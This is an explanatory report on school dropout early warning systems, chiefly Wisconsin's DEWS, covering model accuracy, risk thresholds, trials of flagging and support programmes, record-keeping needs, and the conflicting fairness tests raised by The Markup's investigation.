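- gender, race, disability, English-learner status, low family income and whether the student had ever repeated a grade
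- the student's year group at her school, including its size, average test scores, attendance, suspensions and share of low-income students

The list contains no course grades, which turns out to matter.

Every year, Wisconsin trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent year groups with known graduation results. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Even the most recent of these students were five years ahead of those the model scored, and the gap was wider for younger grades.

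The software's documentation, from Wisconsin DPI, sets out how it built and chose the models:

1. It collected the records of everyone in a given grade and year, followed those students to graduation, and marked each one as on time or not.
2. It divided the records into a training set, a test set and a validation set.
3. It trained about 30 kinds of model on the first set and measured their accuracy on the second.
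4. It selected two groups of models. One had the best ratio of AUC to the square root of running time, so a slow model had to earn its place. The other contained the models that differed most from one another.
5. It combined the models in each group into a joint prediction, because models that make different mistakes can partly correct each other.
6. It scored current students on their last completed grade. A sixth-grader in September got a score from her fifth-grade record.

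Knowles reported an AUC of .86. Perdomo and colleagues calculated an AUC of .80 for the eighth-grade scores that schools actually received, using four year groups whose outcomes had since become known. They also trained a new model on the same inputs, tested it on other students from the same years, and got .86 again, so the inputs can support the higher figure under those conditions. The model schools used probably did worse because it had to forecast for students several years younger than those it was trained on.

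Schools have not been able to use DEWS since the state withdrew it in October 2023. In its letter to districts, Wisconsin DPI called this a "pause" while it explored tools that better met schools' needs. The letter does not mention that The Markup, which published *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), had criticised the system six months earlier. Some of the department's web pages still describe the risk reports in the present tense, below a notice that the data are gone, and name no replacement.

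### The same accuracy, different students

An experiment by Perdomo and colleagues shows how much the choice of inputs matters. They trained one model only on facts about students' surroundings, such as the school's average test scores and the district's income and spending. A second model also used facts about each student, which raised the AUC by .082, to nearly .89. Among these, attendance helped most, followed by test scores.

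The researchers then took the riskiest 11% of students according to each model, about the share that DEWS rated high-risk.

| | Surroundings only | Surroundings and student |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 68% | 61% |
| Male | 52.5% | 63% |
| Average attendance | 91% | 88% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The share of students who will not finish on time is only seven percentage points higher on the second list. The lists differ more in which students they include. The model without data on individual students gives the same score to all students in the same surroundings, so it misses struggling students at strong schools and flags students at weak schools who are doing well.

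### Where to draw the line

A DEWS score ran from 0 to 100. According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of very similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. The statewide threshold was 78.5, and each score had a margin of error, usually about three points. A student was high-risk if the score plus its margin was below 78.5, low-risk if the score minus its margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise. With a three-point margin, a student who scored 74 was high-risk, one who scored 77 was moderate-risk, and one who scored 83 was low-risk.

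Changing the margin therefore moved students between bands even if the threshold did not change. When Wisconsin introduced a new state test, the margins in the preliminary scores for 2016–17 grew. More students were rated moderate-risk, and fewer were rated high-risk or low-risk.

The department chose the 78.5 cutoff early on to get a suitable number of students into each band, and schools could set their own. The scores also underestimated students' chances of graduating. Students in the moderate band scored roughly 76 to 81, but 83% of them graduated on time. The scores still ranked students broadly correctly, so a school could trust the ranking more than the scores themselves.

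Suppose that 80 of 1,000 students will not graduate on time, and that a predictor's threshold is set so that it flags 60% of those 80 and 10% of the other 920. It correctly flags 48 students, wrongly flags 92 and misses 32, so only 34% of its 140 flags are right. The assumed 60% is close to the rate Knowles (2013) reported in *Developing a Statewide Early Warning System* for an early version of the Wisconsin system, which could find more than 60% of future dropouts and late graduates by the end of seventh grade.

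Most of the flags in this example are wrong because the base rate is low, not because the predictor is bad. Few students fail to graduate on time, so 10% of the students who will graduate on time is a larger number than 60% of those who won't. At a school where 300 of 1,000 students will not graduate on time, the same two rates would produce 180 correct flags and 70 false alarms, so 72% of the flags would be right.

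The strict and loose rows below show the effect of moving the threshold. They use invented rates of 40% and 4% for the strict threshold and 80% and 25% for the loose one.

| Threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed students | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 32 | 37 | 48 | 46% |
| Original | 48 | 92 | 32 | 34% |
| Loose | 64 | 230 | 16 | 22% |

Each step from strict to loose finds 16 more students who need help. The first step adds 55 false alarms and the second adds 138, because students further down the list are less and less likely to need help. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a friendly phone call, but Bowers and colleagues warn that some programmes take students out of regular lessons, which could set back a student who was doing fine.

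The real DEWS results are similar to the example. DEWS classified about 11% of students as high-risk and 6% as moderate-risk. Perdomo and colleagues report the share of each band who graduated on time, which gives roughly the following numbers for every 1,000 students.

| Band | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | just under 70% | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 83% | 10 |
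| Low risk | 830 | nearly 97% | 25 |

A school that helped only its high-risk students would reach about half of those who were not going to finish on time. More than a third of those not finishing on time would be in the low-risk band, because it has so many students, even though each one's risk is small.

### Simple rules or learned models

Until the mid-2010s, every widely used early warning system in American schools relied on simple rules, according to Christie and colleagues. A school might flag anyone who missed 20 days or failed a course. Many schools used the "ABC" indicators of attendance, behaviour and course performance. The DEWS dashboard showed similar simple ratings next to its learned score. It rated students high risk on attendance if they had missed more than 20 days in the previous year, and high risk on mobility if they had changed schools more than once. Anyone can check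 such a rule against a student's record in a few seconds, but they can't do the same with a combination of models that has 40 inputs.

Rules for flagging likely dropouts vary widely in quality. The National Research Council's *High School Dropout, Graduation, and Completion Rates* (2011) describes federally funded dropout programmes that chose students using poor indicators, so they served students who would have stayed in school anyway and missed many who most needed help. Bowers and colleagues recalculated the accuracy of 110 dropout flags from earlier research, including the indicators those programmes used.

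| Rule | Dropouts caught | Other students wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, grade 6: attended 80% of the time or less | 23% | 6% | 83% |
| Philadelphia, grade 6: at least one of four warning signs | 60% | 33% | 71% |
| Philadelphia, grade 6: all four warning signs | 4% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Chicago, grade 9: too few credits and more than one failed course | 75% | 16% | 78% |

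The last column, the share of flags that were correct, can mislead when researchers report it alone, because it partly reflects the base rate, the share of all students who drop out. In Philadelphia, 83% of the attendance rule's flags were correct, but more than half of all students in that study dropped out, and the rule missed three-quarters of them. In a national sample where only 9% dropped out, a statistical model that tracked students' high-school grades term by term caught 92% of dropouts and wrongly flagged 18% of other students. Only 34% of its flags were correct, although it was a much better detector than the Philadelphia rule.

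The Chicago rule does surprisingly well, with an AUC of .80, the same as DEWS achieved in use. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of dropouts caught against the share of other students wrongly flagged. The Chicago rule gives only a single point on that graph, so its area is calculated by joining the point to the graph's corners. The comparison is uneven because the Chicago rule uses ninth-grade results and the main DEWS model had only eighth-grade ones. But the rule also used course credits and failures, which DEWS did not have, and Bowers and colleagues found that low or failing grades were the most accurate flags among those based on a single point in time.

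A rule can also look good because it predicts something that is about to happen. ASCD's *Dropouts Finding the Needles in the Haystack* reports on a district where 23% of ninth-graders, and 84% of those who dropped out that year, had at least one of three risk factors. These included long suspensions in eighth or ninth grade, so some of the warnings came in the same year the students dropped out.

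One way to measure how much a learned model adds is to keep the inputs the same and change only the method. Alam did this and found that logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, performed about as well as more complex algorithms.

Another way is to add inputs. Christie and colleagues trained a separate model on each type of record and compared each with the full model. The last column shows what share of the students ranked in the top 16% for risk had a bad outcome.

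| Inputs | AUC | Right among the riskiest 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | .808 | 49% |
| Attendance only | .852 | 55% |
| Changes of home or school | .860 | 55% |
| Academic record only | .914 | 68% |
| All inputs | .941 | 72% |

Using all inputs instead of the academic record alone finds about six more students in every 1,000. The academic model is also machine-learned, so a simple rule about failed courses would probably do worse. All the results in the table probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers worked for the company that sells it, and they tested it on complete years of records, whereas counsellors see scores partway through the year. The predicted outcome also includes repeating a grade, sometimes in the same year as the marks the model uses, which gives course grades an advantage over other inputs.

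*Predicting Student Dropout Risk With A Dual-Modal Abrupt Behavioral Changes Approach* (2025) reports a larger gain, 15% better accuracy than traditional methods, from a model that detects sudden changes in a student's marks and behaviour. The gain may come as much from the new kind of input as from a better algorithm. A yearly attendance total doesn't distinguish a student who misses a day every week from one who stops coming in April.

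On this evidence, a school choosing a predictor should care more about which records it uses than about how sophisticated the model is. A learned model does have the practical advantage of ranking everyone, so a school with time for 50 students can take the top 50, whereas a rule flags everyone who meets it, whether that is 20 students or 200. In *On Early Warning Systems in Education*, Knowles complains that most research measures how accurate a particular model is without addressing how much accuracy is enough. A school should also compare a model with what it would otherwise do. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that organisations without a predictive model usually use rules written by people.

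### What school records leave out

Wisconsin left the score blank when a student had too little data from the previous year, and warned schools that a blank did not mean the student was at low risk of dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues had both a prediction and an outcome for about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts. Wisconsin has roughly 65,000 students in each grade, or 260,000 over four years, so about one in six may be missing from the accuracy figures.

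Other students' scores are based on outdated data. The state cancelled its tests in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, so eighth-graders in 2020–21 were scored on their sixth-grade test results. A student who had fallen badly behind in seventh grade would have seemed at lower risk of dropping out than she was.

Students who move often are especially hard to label as graduates or dropouts. Wisconsin treated frequent moves as a warning sign, but when a student leaves the state or the vendor's network, her outcome is missing from the data. Infinite Campus drops such students from its training data, so its model learns mostly from those who stayed. A model trained using Philadelphia's approach of counting them as dropouts would partly learn to predict which families are about to move.

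Small districts may have too few former students to train a model. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), an overview of AI in schools, suggests using data from other districts. *A Better Cold-Start for Early Prediction of Student At-Risk* tested a version of this by averaging models from districts with long records, and reached accuracy comparable to that of published models. The small district has to assume that its students resemble those in the other districts.

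Even a complete record mixes students' actions with schools' decisions about them. If two students at different schools get into the same kind of fight and only one school suspends, only one student's record shows a suspension. Disability labels also depend on adults' judgement, and Perdomo and colleagues note that some of them, such as emotional behavioural disability, are strongly correlated with race and income.

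The outcomes have the same problem. Suppose a school once had an excellent tutor who got most of its frequently absent students to graduation. A model trained on those years would learn to treat absence there as a minor risk. If the tutor has since left, the model will give today's absent students low risk scores when they most need help. A model trained at a school that gave earlier students little support would learn to predict failure, and its predictions would not show whether a student there would do well with better teaching.

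Perdomo and colleagues found that five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for about 10% of the state's dropouts. They also found that in most schools, nearly all students had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, even when the model used their individual attendance and test scores. A high-risk score at one of those five schools may therefore reflect the school more than the student.

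## Whether flagging a student leads to useful help

A dropout predictor estimates only whether a student is *at risk*, meaning that she is unlikely to finish on time if nothing changes. Even an accurate predictor doesn't show whether she is *likely to benefit*, meaning that a particular kind of help would raise her chance of finishing, or whether she will be *reached*, meaning that somebody will offer her that help and she will take it up.

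Suppose a school has 50 places in an after-school maths class and two groups of 50 students who might fill them.

| Group | Finish on time without the class | Finish on time with it | Extra graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk: rarely in school, often working evenings | 40% | 42% | 1 |
| Medium risk: in school most days but failing maths | 70% | 84% | 7 |

A school that filled the class from the top of its risk list would gain one graduate instead of seven. If it chose medium-risk students and only half of them turned up, it would gain three or four. The highest-risk group might gain more from a different programme, such as help with housing.

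Estimating how much help benefits students, unlike estimating their risk, requires comparing similar students who did and did not get the help, ideally after assigning it at random. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) used a large experiment that reminded students to renew their financial aid. It estimated whether the reminders worked on average and which students they helped most.

Even when staff know who would benefit from help, they may not act on it. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which some employment caseworkers got a tool that recommended the programme with the largest estimated benefit for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

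### Did Wisconsin's labels raise graduation rates?

Wisconsin's dropout predictor, DEWS, ranked students by risk fairly well, with an AUC of .80. Perdomo and colleagues also tried to find out whether it helped anyone graduate, which was harder to establish because students labeled high-risk differ from other students in many ways besides the label.

The researchers used a method called *regression discontinuity*, which compares students just on either side of a threshold. DEWS rated a student high-risk if her score plus its margin of error, u, was below 78.5. A student at 78.4 and one at 78.6 are nearly alike, but the first was labelled high-risk and the second moderate-risk. The effect of the label is

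τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5]

where Y(high) is 1 if the student would graduate on time with a high-risk label and 0 if she would not, Y(moderate) is the same for a moderate-risk label, and E is the average over students at the threshold. To estimate τ, the researchers fitted one line to graduation rates just below the threshold and another to those just above, then measured the gap where the lines met it. They included only students in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, about two-thirds of districts.

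| Change of label | Distance from threshold | Students | Change in graduation rate, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | within 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high | within half a point | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high | within 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate | within 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

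The main result, in the first row, is that the high-risk label may have raised the graduation rate by about five percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight fall. The estimate halves when the researchers include students up to two points away, although they consider their conclusions robust to this choice. All four estimates are positive, but the three for the high-risk label use overlapping groups of students, so they are not independent evidence of a gain.

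A second test also showed no sign of an effect. If the scores and labels had changed what happened to students, adding them to a model that already used the students' records should have improved its predictions. The model's AUC was .863 with them and .862 without them. This test works only if the yearly changes to the DEWS model amounted to random variation in students' scores, which the researchers could not confirm.

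A gain of five points would matter to those students. If it held for all students labeled high-risk, about 11% of the total, Wisconsin would have roughly five more on-time graduates per 1,000 students. But the study measured the effect only near the threshold, where most students graduate anyway, so it cannot show how the label affected a student with a score of 40. It also compared two labels within DEWS, so it did not measure the effect of having DEWS compared with having no such system.

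Wisconsin recommended, but did not require, that schools help high-risk students first. Perdomo and colleagues could see whether a district had logged on, but not whether a counsellor then called a student or found her a tutor. The unclear result could mean that the help was weak, that few students received it, or that moderate-risk students received much the same help.

### Choosing schools instead of students

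Perdomo and colleagues asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. Of the students they would flag using only school and district data, 68% graduated, compared with 61% when they also used individual records. But they argue that helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

The argument depends on how much a student's chance of graduating can rise. If help adds five percentage points to that chance, any student who starts below 95% can gain the full five. No student on the school-based list had an individual predicted chance above 85%, so helping 100 students from either list would produce five more graduates.

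This assumes that the help adds the same number of points for every student. If the help instead enabled one in ten of the students who would otherwise not finish to graduate, the individual list would do better. A hundred students from that list include 39 who would otherwise not finish, and a hundred from the school-based list include 32, so the gains would be 3.9 and 3.2 graduates, a difference of about a fifth. Nobody has run a trial of the two approaches in Wisconsin, so the conclusion that they perform equally depends on the assumption that every student gains the same amount.

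School-level data work well in Wisconsin because its districts are heavily segregated by income and race. At the five high schools that account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, more than two-thirds of students are Black or Hispanic and more than 90% come from low-income families. Students within a school also tend to have similar test scores. In 80% of schools, maths scores vary less within the school than across the state. If every school had the same mix of students, this would be true of about half.

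In a state where rich and poor students attend the same schools, a school's average would be much less informative about each student. Perdomo and colleagues think their findings may hold in similar states such as Minnesota or Illinois, but warn against applying them to places like New York City.

Even in Wisconsin, the school-based list omits many students who might need help. About 10% of all students, nearly as many as the list contains, were not on it even though their individual predicted chance of graduating was below 90%. Perdomo and colleagues respond that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them. That may be true, but staff would still have to notice which students need help.

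Targeting whole schools also allows other kinds of help. A state can reduce class sizes or repair buildings at a struggling school, which it cannot do for one student at a time. It can also start helping when children enter school, without waiting for a record of absences or failed tests.

### Trials in schools

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) in 73 high schools in the American Midwest. In 2014–15, 37 schools chosen at random adopted the system and the other 36 carried on as usual. The study covered 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school. Because the schools were assigned at random, later differences between the two groups are more likely to come from the system itself.

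| After one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% | No |
| Had at least one suspension | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to be on track | 14% | 14% | No |

The drops in absence and course failure are encouraging, especially because few schools used the system fully. According to REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* (EWIMS), only two schools implemented the full model at a moderate or high level, and eight stopped using it during the year. Schools had trouble importing data, lost trained staff and had too little time. It is unclear how the system achieved its effects, since EWIMS schools neither reviewed data more often nor offered more kinds of help than the other schools.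 The study ended too early to measure graduation.

*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in 41 high schools of a more expensive version, in which a half-time staff member monitored ninth-graders' warning signs and arranged help. The two main outcomes, average attendance and course credits, did not improve significantly, but fewer students were chronically absent. The researchers think the trial found little partly because comparison schools had already adopted similar practices.

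These results may partly reflect where the thresholds are. In a 180-day school year, a student who misses 17 days instead of 19 does not count as chronically absent, although her attendance is hardly different. Staff who watch a threshold may concentrate on students close to it. MDRC, a research organisation, found that Diplomas Now, a programme of school-based support teams, increased the share of students with no early warning signs in its first year of working with them, which was an explicit aim of the teams. Such gains are worth having, but Faria and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether reducing the warning signs makes students more likely to graduate. Absence may predict dropout partly because both have the same cause, such as illness at home.

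The largest trial measured dropout and separated the effect of a risk list from the effect of the help that came with it. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, randomly divided 4,000 primary schools in Guatemala into four groups of 1,000. More than a third of sixth-graders there did not go on to seventh grade.

| What the school received | Change in dropout, in percentage points |
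|---|---|
| Half-day training and a guide to preventing dropout | −1.5 |
| The same, plus a list of high-risk students | −1.1 |
| The same, plus the list and monthly reminders | −1.3 |
| Nothing | comparison group |

All three reductions are statistically significant, but the differences between them are not. By chance, the schools that received an intervention had started with slightly higher dropout, so the researchers compared each school with its own earlier record. The whole programme cost less than $3 per student. Telling teachers how to help seems to have produced most of the benefit, and there is no sign that the list reduced total dropout further.

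The list may still have changed who received help. Before the programme, boys were about 13% less likely than girls to drop out, but principals were 50% more likely to name a boy as at risk. In schools with training alone, dropout fell by 3.2 points among boys but did not fall among girls. In schools with the list, the estimated reductions were the same for both sexes. The researchers see this as suggestive evidence that the list corrected a bias.

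Almost all the benefit went to students with a high predicted risk, whose dropout rate fell by up to three percentage points. So in this programme, unlike in the invented maths class, predicted risk was a reasonable guide to who would benefit. The result is also evidence against assuming that help benefits everyone equally.

Two publications describe a study in Pasco County, Florida, with less encouraging results. Yusuf Canbolat, a district analyst, compared students just above and below the number of absences that triggered an alert to staff, rather than assigning alerts at random. *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, published by SDP, a Harvard education data programme, reports no overall effect on attendance. Alerts did reduce chronic absence among better-off students, by 1.3 percentage points according to CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024) and by 1.9 points, from 5.9% to 4.0%, according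 to SDP. Neither publication explains why the two figures differ.

Teachers and social workers told Canbolat that low-income students missed school because of unstable housing, family illness and the need to look after younger siblings. Staff responded to an alert by contacting the family and stressing the importance of attendance. Parents who need a child at home to look after a sibling probably already know that school is important, so this reminder is unlikely to help them.

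### Trials in colleges

Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports a randomised trial at 11 large American public universities. The students came from low-income families or were the first in their families to attend college. Students assigned to the programme had an extra adviser, regular degree planning and support prompted partly by a predictive alert system. Most of these advisers began with 150 students or fewer, a much lighter load than usual.

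The six-year graduation rate was 70% both with and without the programme. With 10,037 students in the final analysis, a large average benefit is very unlikely. Ten of the universities ended the programme after three years, and some never offered all its parts.

Georgia State University continued the programme for six years, and its graduation rate was seven percentage points higher in the programme group. Supporters of predictive advising often cite this result. It deserves to be taken seriously because Georgia State led the project and had reorganised its own advising along similar lines. But Ithaka S+R counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. With 11 universities, one such result on graduation would not be surprising even if the programme had no effect. Students also received extra advisers and degree planning, so the trial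 cannot show how much of the gain came from the alerts.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied 5,269 meetings that five Georgia State advisers logged over four years. The advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers compared students with similar university records. If the advisers' choices were still related to students' later results, the advisers may have known something the records did not contain.

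Five kinds of help passed this test, and the researchers estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly based on such knowledge. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. The test cannot prove that the advisers had expertise, because the help itself could also have changed the results. Still, the result suggests that a university that bought the software and cut its advisers might lose much of the benefit.

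*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2022) reports a Dutch experiment that came closer to testing the effect of risk information alone. Student counsellors at a large university received information about individual students' dropout risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling that used it did not reduce first-year dropout or improve academic performance.

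### Scores or support?

The case for individual scores is strongest when staff have little time and do not know their students well. A counsellor with 400 students cannot interview each one in September, and a school average does not help her choose between them. *Evaluation of the Ninth Grade Success Initiative* notes that staff often lack a way to tell which ninth-graders are doing well. In Guatemala, staff had officially flagged fewer than 5% of the students who then dropped out, while the model identified 82%. Flagging a student meant extra paperwork, though, so teachers may have known about more of them than they reported. Individual scores can also identify a struggling student at a successful school, whom a school-based programme would miss.

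These advantages are smaller where teachers already know every student. Perdomo and colleagues found that Wisconsin's small rural districts used DEWS less, probably for this reason. A school with enough staff to meet with every student who is failing a course may gain little from ranking them.

The case for spending on support instead is that finding at-risk students is seldom the main obstacle to helping them. Wisconsin's system ranked students reasonably well and the Dutch one identified them accurately, but neither produced a clear gain. Guatemala's schools reduced dropout without a list of at-risk students. Liu and colleagues point out that a predictor's full cost includes the staff time to run and maintain it, and that providing more help may do more good than improving how an organisation rations it.

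A district that saves money on prediction and spends it on student support may still not get a programme that works. In *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*, Dee, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) tested an established support programme with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban districts. Its overall effect on graduation was small and not statistically significant, and the results varied between sites and over time.

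A school should decide what help to offer before it starts scoring students. If it has a programme with good evidence behind it but too few places, dropout-risk scores may be a sensible way to fill them, provided that the students with high scores are also the ones who benefit. More accurate predictions won't make up for the lack of such a programme.

Schools can also use individual students' records to improve without singling anyone out. Allensworth, in *Early Warning Indicators in Chicago Schools*, argues that schools can use patterns in attendance and course results to find structural obstacles to graduation. For instance, if half of a school's ninth-graders are failing the same algebra course, the school should probably examine the course before contacting their parents.

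### What a school needs to record

Many institutions cannot tell whether their system works, because they record students' predicted risk and outcomes but not the help given in between. To try to work around this gap, da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, used data on 32,593 Open University course enrolments to model weekly withdrawal risk. They then simulated support for students who had been inactive for a week. More students stayed in the simulation, but only because the researchers assumed that support reduces risk. They say the gains are not estimates of a real effect.

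Advisers at Georgia State kept unusually detailed logs of the help they gave students. But Schechtman and colleagues could not check whether advisers had followed the risk scores, because the old scores were not available to them.

A school that wants to judge its system needs to keep the following for every student, including those it did not flag:

- **The prediction:** the score, its date, the model version and the threshold in force.
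- **The response:** whether a member of staff saw the score, what they decided and why.
- **The help:** what the school offered, when it began, how much the student received and whether she turned it down.
- **Other support:** tutoring, counselling or financial aid that she got without a flag.
- **The outcome:** whether she finished on time, left or transferred, and the date.

A school needs records of unflagged students for comparison. If it looks only at flagged students and 70% of them graduate, it can't tell whether the help worked or whether 70% would have graduated anyway. Also, when help prevents a correctly flagged student from dropping out, the warning looks like a false alarm.

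Even with good records, the comparison between helped and unhelped students can be unfair, because counsellors may choose the students they think will respond. If a programme has 30 places and 60 equally suitable students, a lottery would give the school two similar groups. Where a lottery is unacceptable, the school can apply a fixed threshold and compare students on either side of it, as Perdomo and colleagues did. This works only if staff treat the two sides differently and record any exceptions.

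One school will rarely have enough students to measure whether flagging affects graduation. The Wisconsin estimate was based on 1,888 students near the threshold and still had a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points in each direction. Districts would need to record help in the same way and pool several years of data. A single school can at least find out how many of its flagged students received any help.

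## Fairness tests and why they conflict

A school that keeps every student's prediction and outcome can also check whether its predictor treats some groups of students worse than others. Several tests can do this, and each measures a different kind of unfairness.

| Test | What should be the same in every group | What a student could say if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | The share of all students who get a flag | "The list is full of people from my group." |
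| Equal false-alarm rates | The share of on-time finishers who get a flag | "I was going to graduate anyway, and students like me get flagged more often." |
| Equal missed-student rates | The share of students who don't finish on time and got no flag | "I needed help, and in another group I would probably have got it." |
| Calibration within groups | The share who don't finish on time, among students with the same risk score | "My 40% doesn't mean the same as her 40%." |

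Passing these tests does not make a predictor useful. A school that flagged a tenth of its students at random would, on average, have equal flag rates, false-alarm rates and missed-student rates in every group. It would fail only on calibration, because a flag would be right more often in groups where fewer students finish.

Calibration is a test of scores, but many schools see only a flag. The matching test for flags, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, is whether the same share of them is correct in every group. Flags based on calibrated scores can still fail this test, since the flagged students in one group may be much further past the threshold than those in another.

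### Two groups with different base rates

Suppose a predictor covers two groups of 1,000 students. In Group A, 20% will not finish on time, and in Group B, 5% will not. In both groups, the predictor flags 60% of these students, and half of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will not finish on time | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 30 |
| Missed | 80 | 20 |
| Will finish on time | 800 | 950 |
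| False alarms | 120 | 30 |
| **False-alarm rate** | **15%** | **3.2%** |
| Flag rate | 24% | 6% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and students who need help are equally likely to be flagged. But a student who will finish on time is nearly five times as likely to be wrongly flagged if she belongs to Group A.

Closing this gap creates others. The school could cut Group A's false-alarm rate to 3.2% and keep half of the flags right, but it could then flag only about 50 students there, including just 25 of the 200 who need help. Or it could raise Group B's rate to 15% by flagging another 112 students who will finish. Only 17% of Group B's flags would then be right, and nobody in Group A would be better off.

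Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind the example. In this report's terms it is

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − R)/R × C

where F is the false-alarm rate, p the base rate of not finishing on time, R the share of flags that are right, and C the share of non-finishers the predictor catches. If R and C are the same in both groups, F depends only on p/(1 − p), which is 0.25 in Group A and 0.053 in Group B. The false-alarm rates can then be equal only if the base rates are equal or the predictor never raises a false alarm.

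A similar result holds for scores without any threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that students who finish have the same average score in both groups, and that students who do not finish also have the same average score in both groups.

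The reason takes only a few lines. Let x be the average risk score of students who do not finish and y the average score of those who do. Calibration means that the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

p = px + (1 − p)y, which gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p)

If calibrated scores have the same average for non-finishers in both groups, and the same average for finishers, then the share of students who don't finish must also be the same in both groups. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every non-finisher scores 100% and every finisher scores 0%. For example, suppose 20% of Group A and 5% of Group B don't finish. If non-finishers in both groups have an average score of 50%, finishers must average 12.5% in Group A and 2.6% in Group B.

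Accepting roughly equal rates helps only a little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. A counsellor who estimated every student's risk by hand would face the same conflict too.

Both papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that rates how likely an American defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. COMPAS's developer replied that its high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both races. Both claims could be true because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data Chouldechova used.

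The comparison between courts and schools is limited because a high-risk rating in court can mean a harsher penalty, whereas one in school is supposed to bring help. Failing to flag a student who needs help is the worse error if flags lead to tutoring, but flagging a student by mistake is worse if they lead to lower expectations. A district therefore has to know what its schools do with flags before it can decide which fairness test matters most.

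### The Markup's investigation of Wisconsin

Wisconsin schools used the state's dropout predictor, DEWS, in very different ways. According to the news outlet The Markup, middle schools in Racine once used it to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. The Markup criticised DEWS in 2023, and the system was later withdrawn.

The investigation began with a public-records request, *DEWS and CCREWS district data*, in which reporter Todd Feathers asked the state's Department of Public Instruction how many students of each race had received each risk label, by district, from 2012 to 2021. The department sent the data but removed values for groups smaller than 20. The Markup also examined unpublished research by the department, interviewed students and officials, and collected responses from 80 of the state's more than 400 districts. Of the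 districts that responded, 38% used the predictions.

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time, and wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. It also reported that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

"Wrong nearly three-quarters of the time" refers to the share of DEWS flags that were wrong. The share of on-time graduates whom DEWS wrongly flagged is much smaller. In the figures from Perdomo and colleagues used earlier, about 77 of every 110 students DEWS labeled high-risk graduated on time, so 70% of the flags were wrong. Those 77 made up about 8% of all students who graduated on time.

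The distinction also matters for race. In the year before the investigation, 94% of White students, 82% of Hispanic students and 71% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time. If a predictor's flags were equally reliable for all three groups and it caught the same share of non-graduates in each, by Chouldechova's formula it would still wrongly flag Black graduates at about six times the rate for White graduates, and Hispanic graduates at more than three times. A large gap in this rate would therefore be expected even if DEWS's flags had been equally reliable for all three groups.

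The share of flags that were wrong may even have been higher for White students. Perdomo and colleagues found that White students graduated more often than non-White students with the same DEWS score, so a low score was more likely to understate a White student's chance of graduating. The disadvantage that The Markup describes for Black and Hispanic students is easier to explain as a higher share of graduates wrongly flagged.

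This miscalibration leads to the opposite complaint. Among students who had an actual 80% chance of graduating, DEWS gave White students scores of around 35 and non-White students scores closer to 60. Both scores are well below the cutoff of 78.5, so both groups would count as high-risk, but a counsellor who worked up from the lowest score would reach the White students first. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar pattern for disability and family income. DEWS was more accurate for disadvantaged students but ranked them behind classmates who were equally at risk. They could not tell whether this had widened the gaps in graduation.

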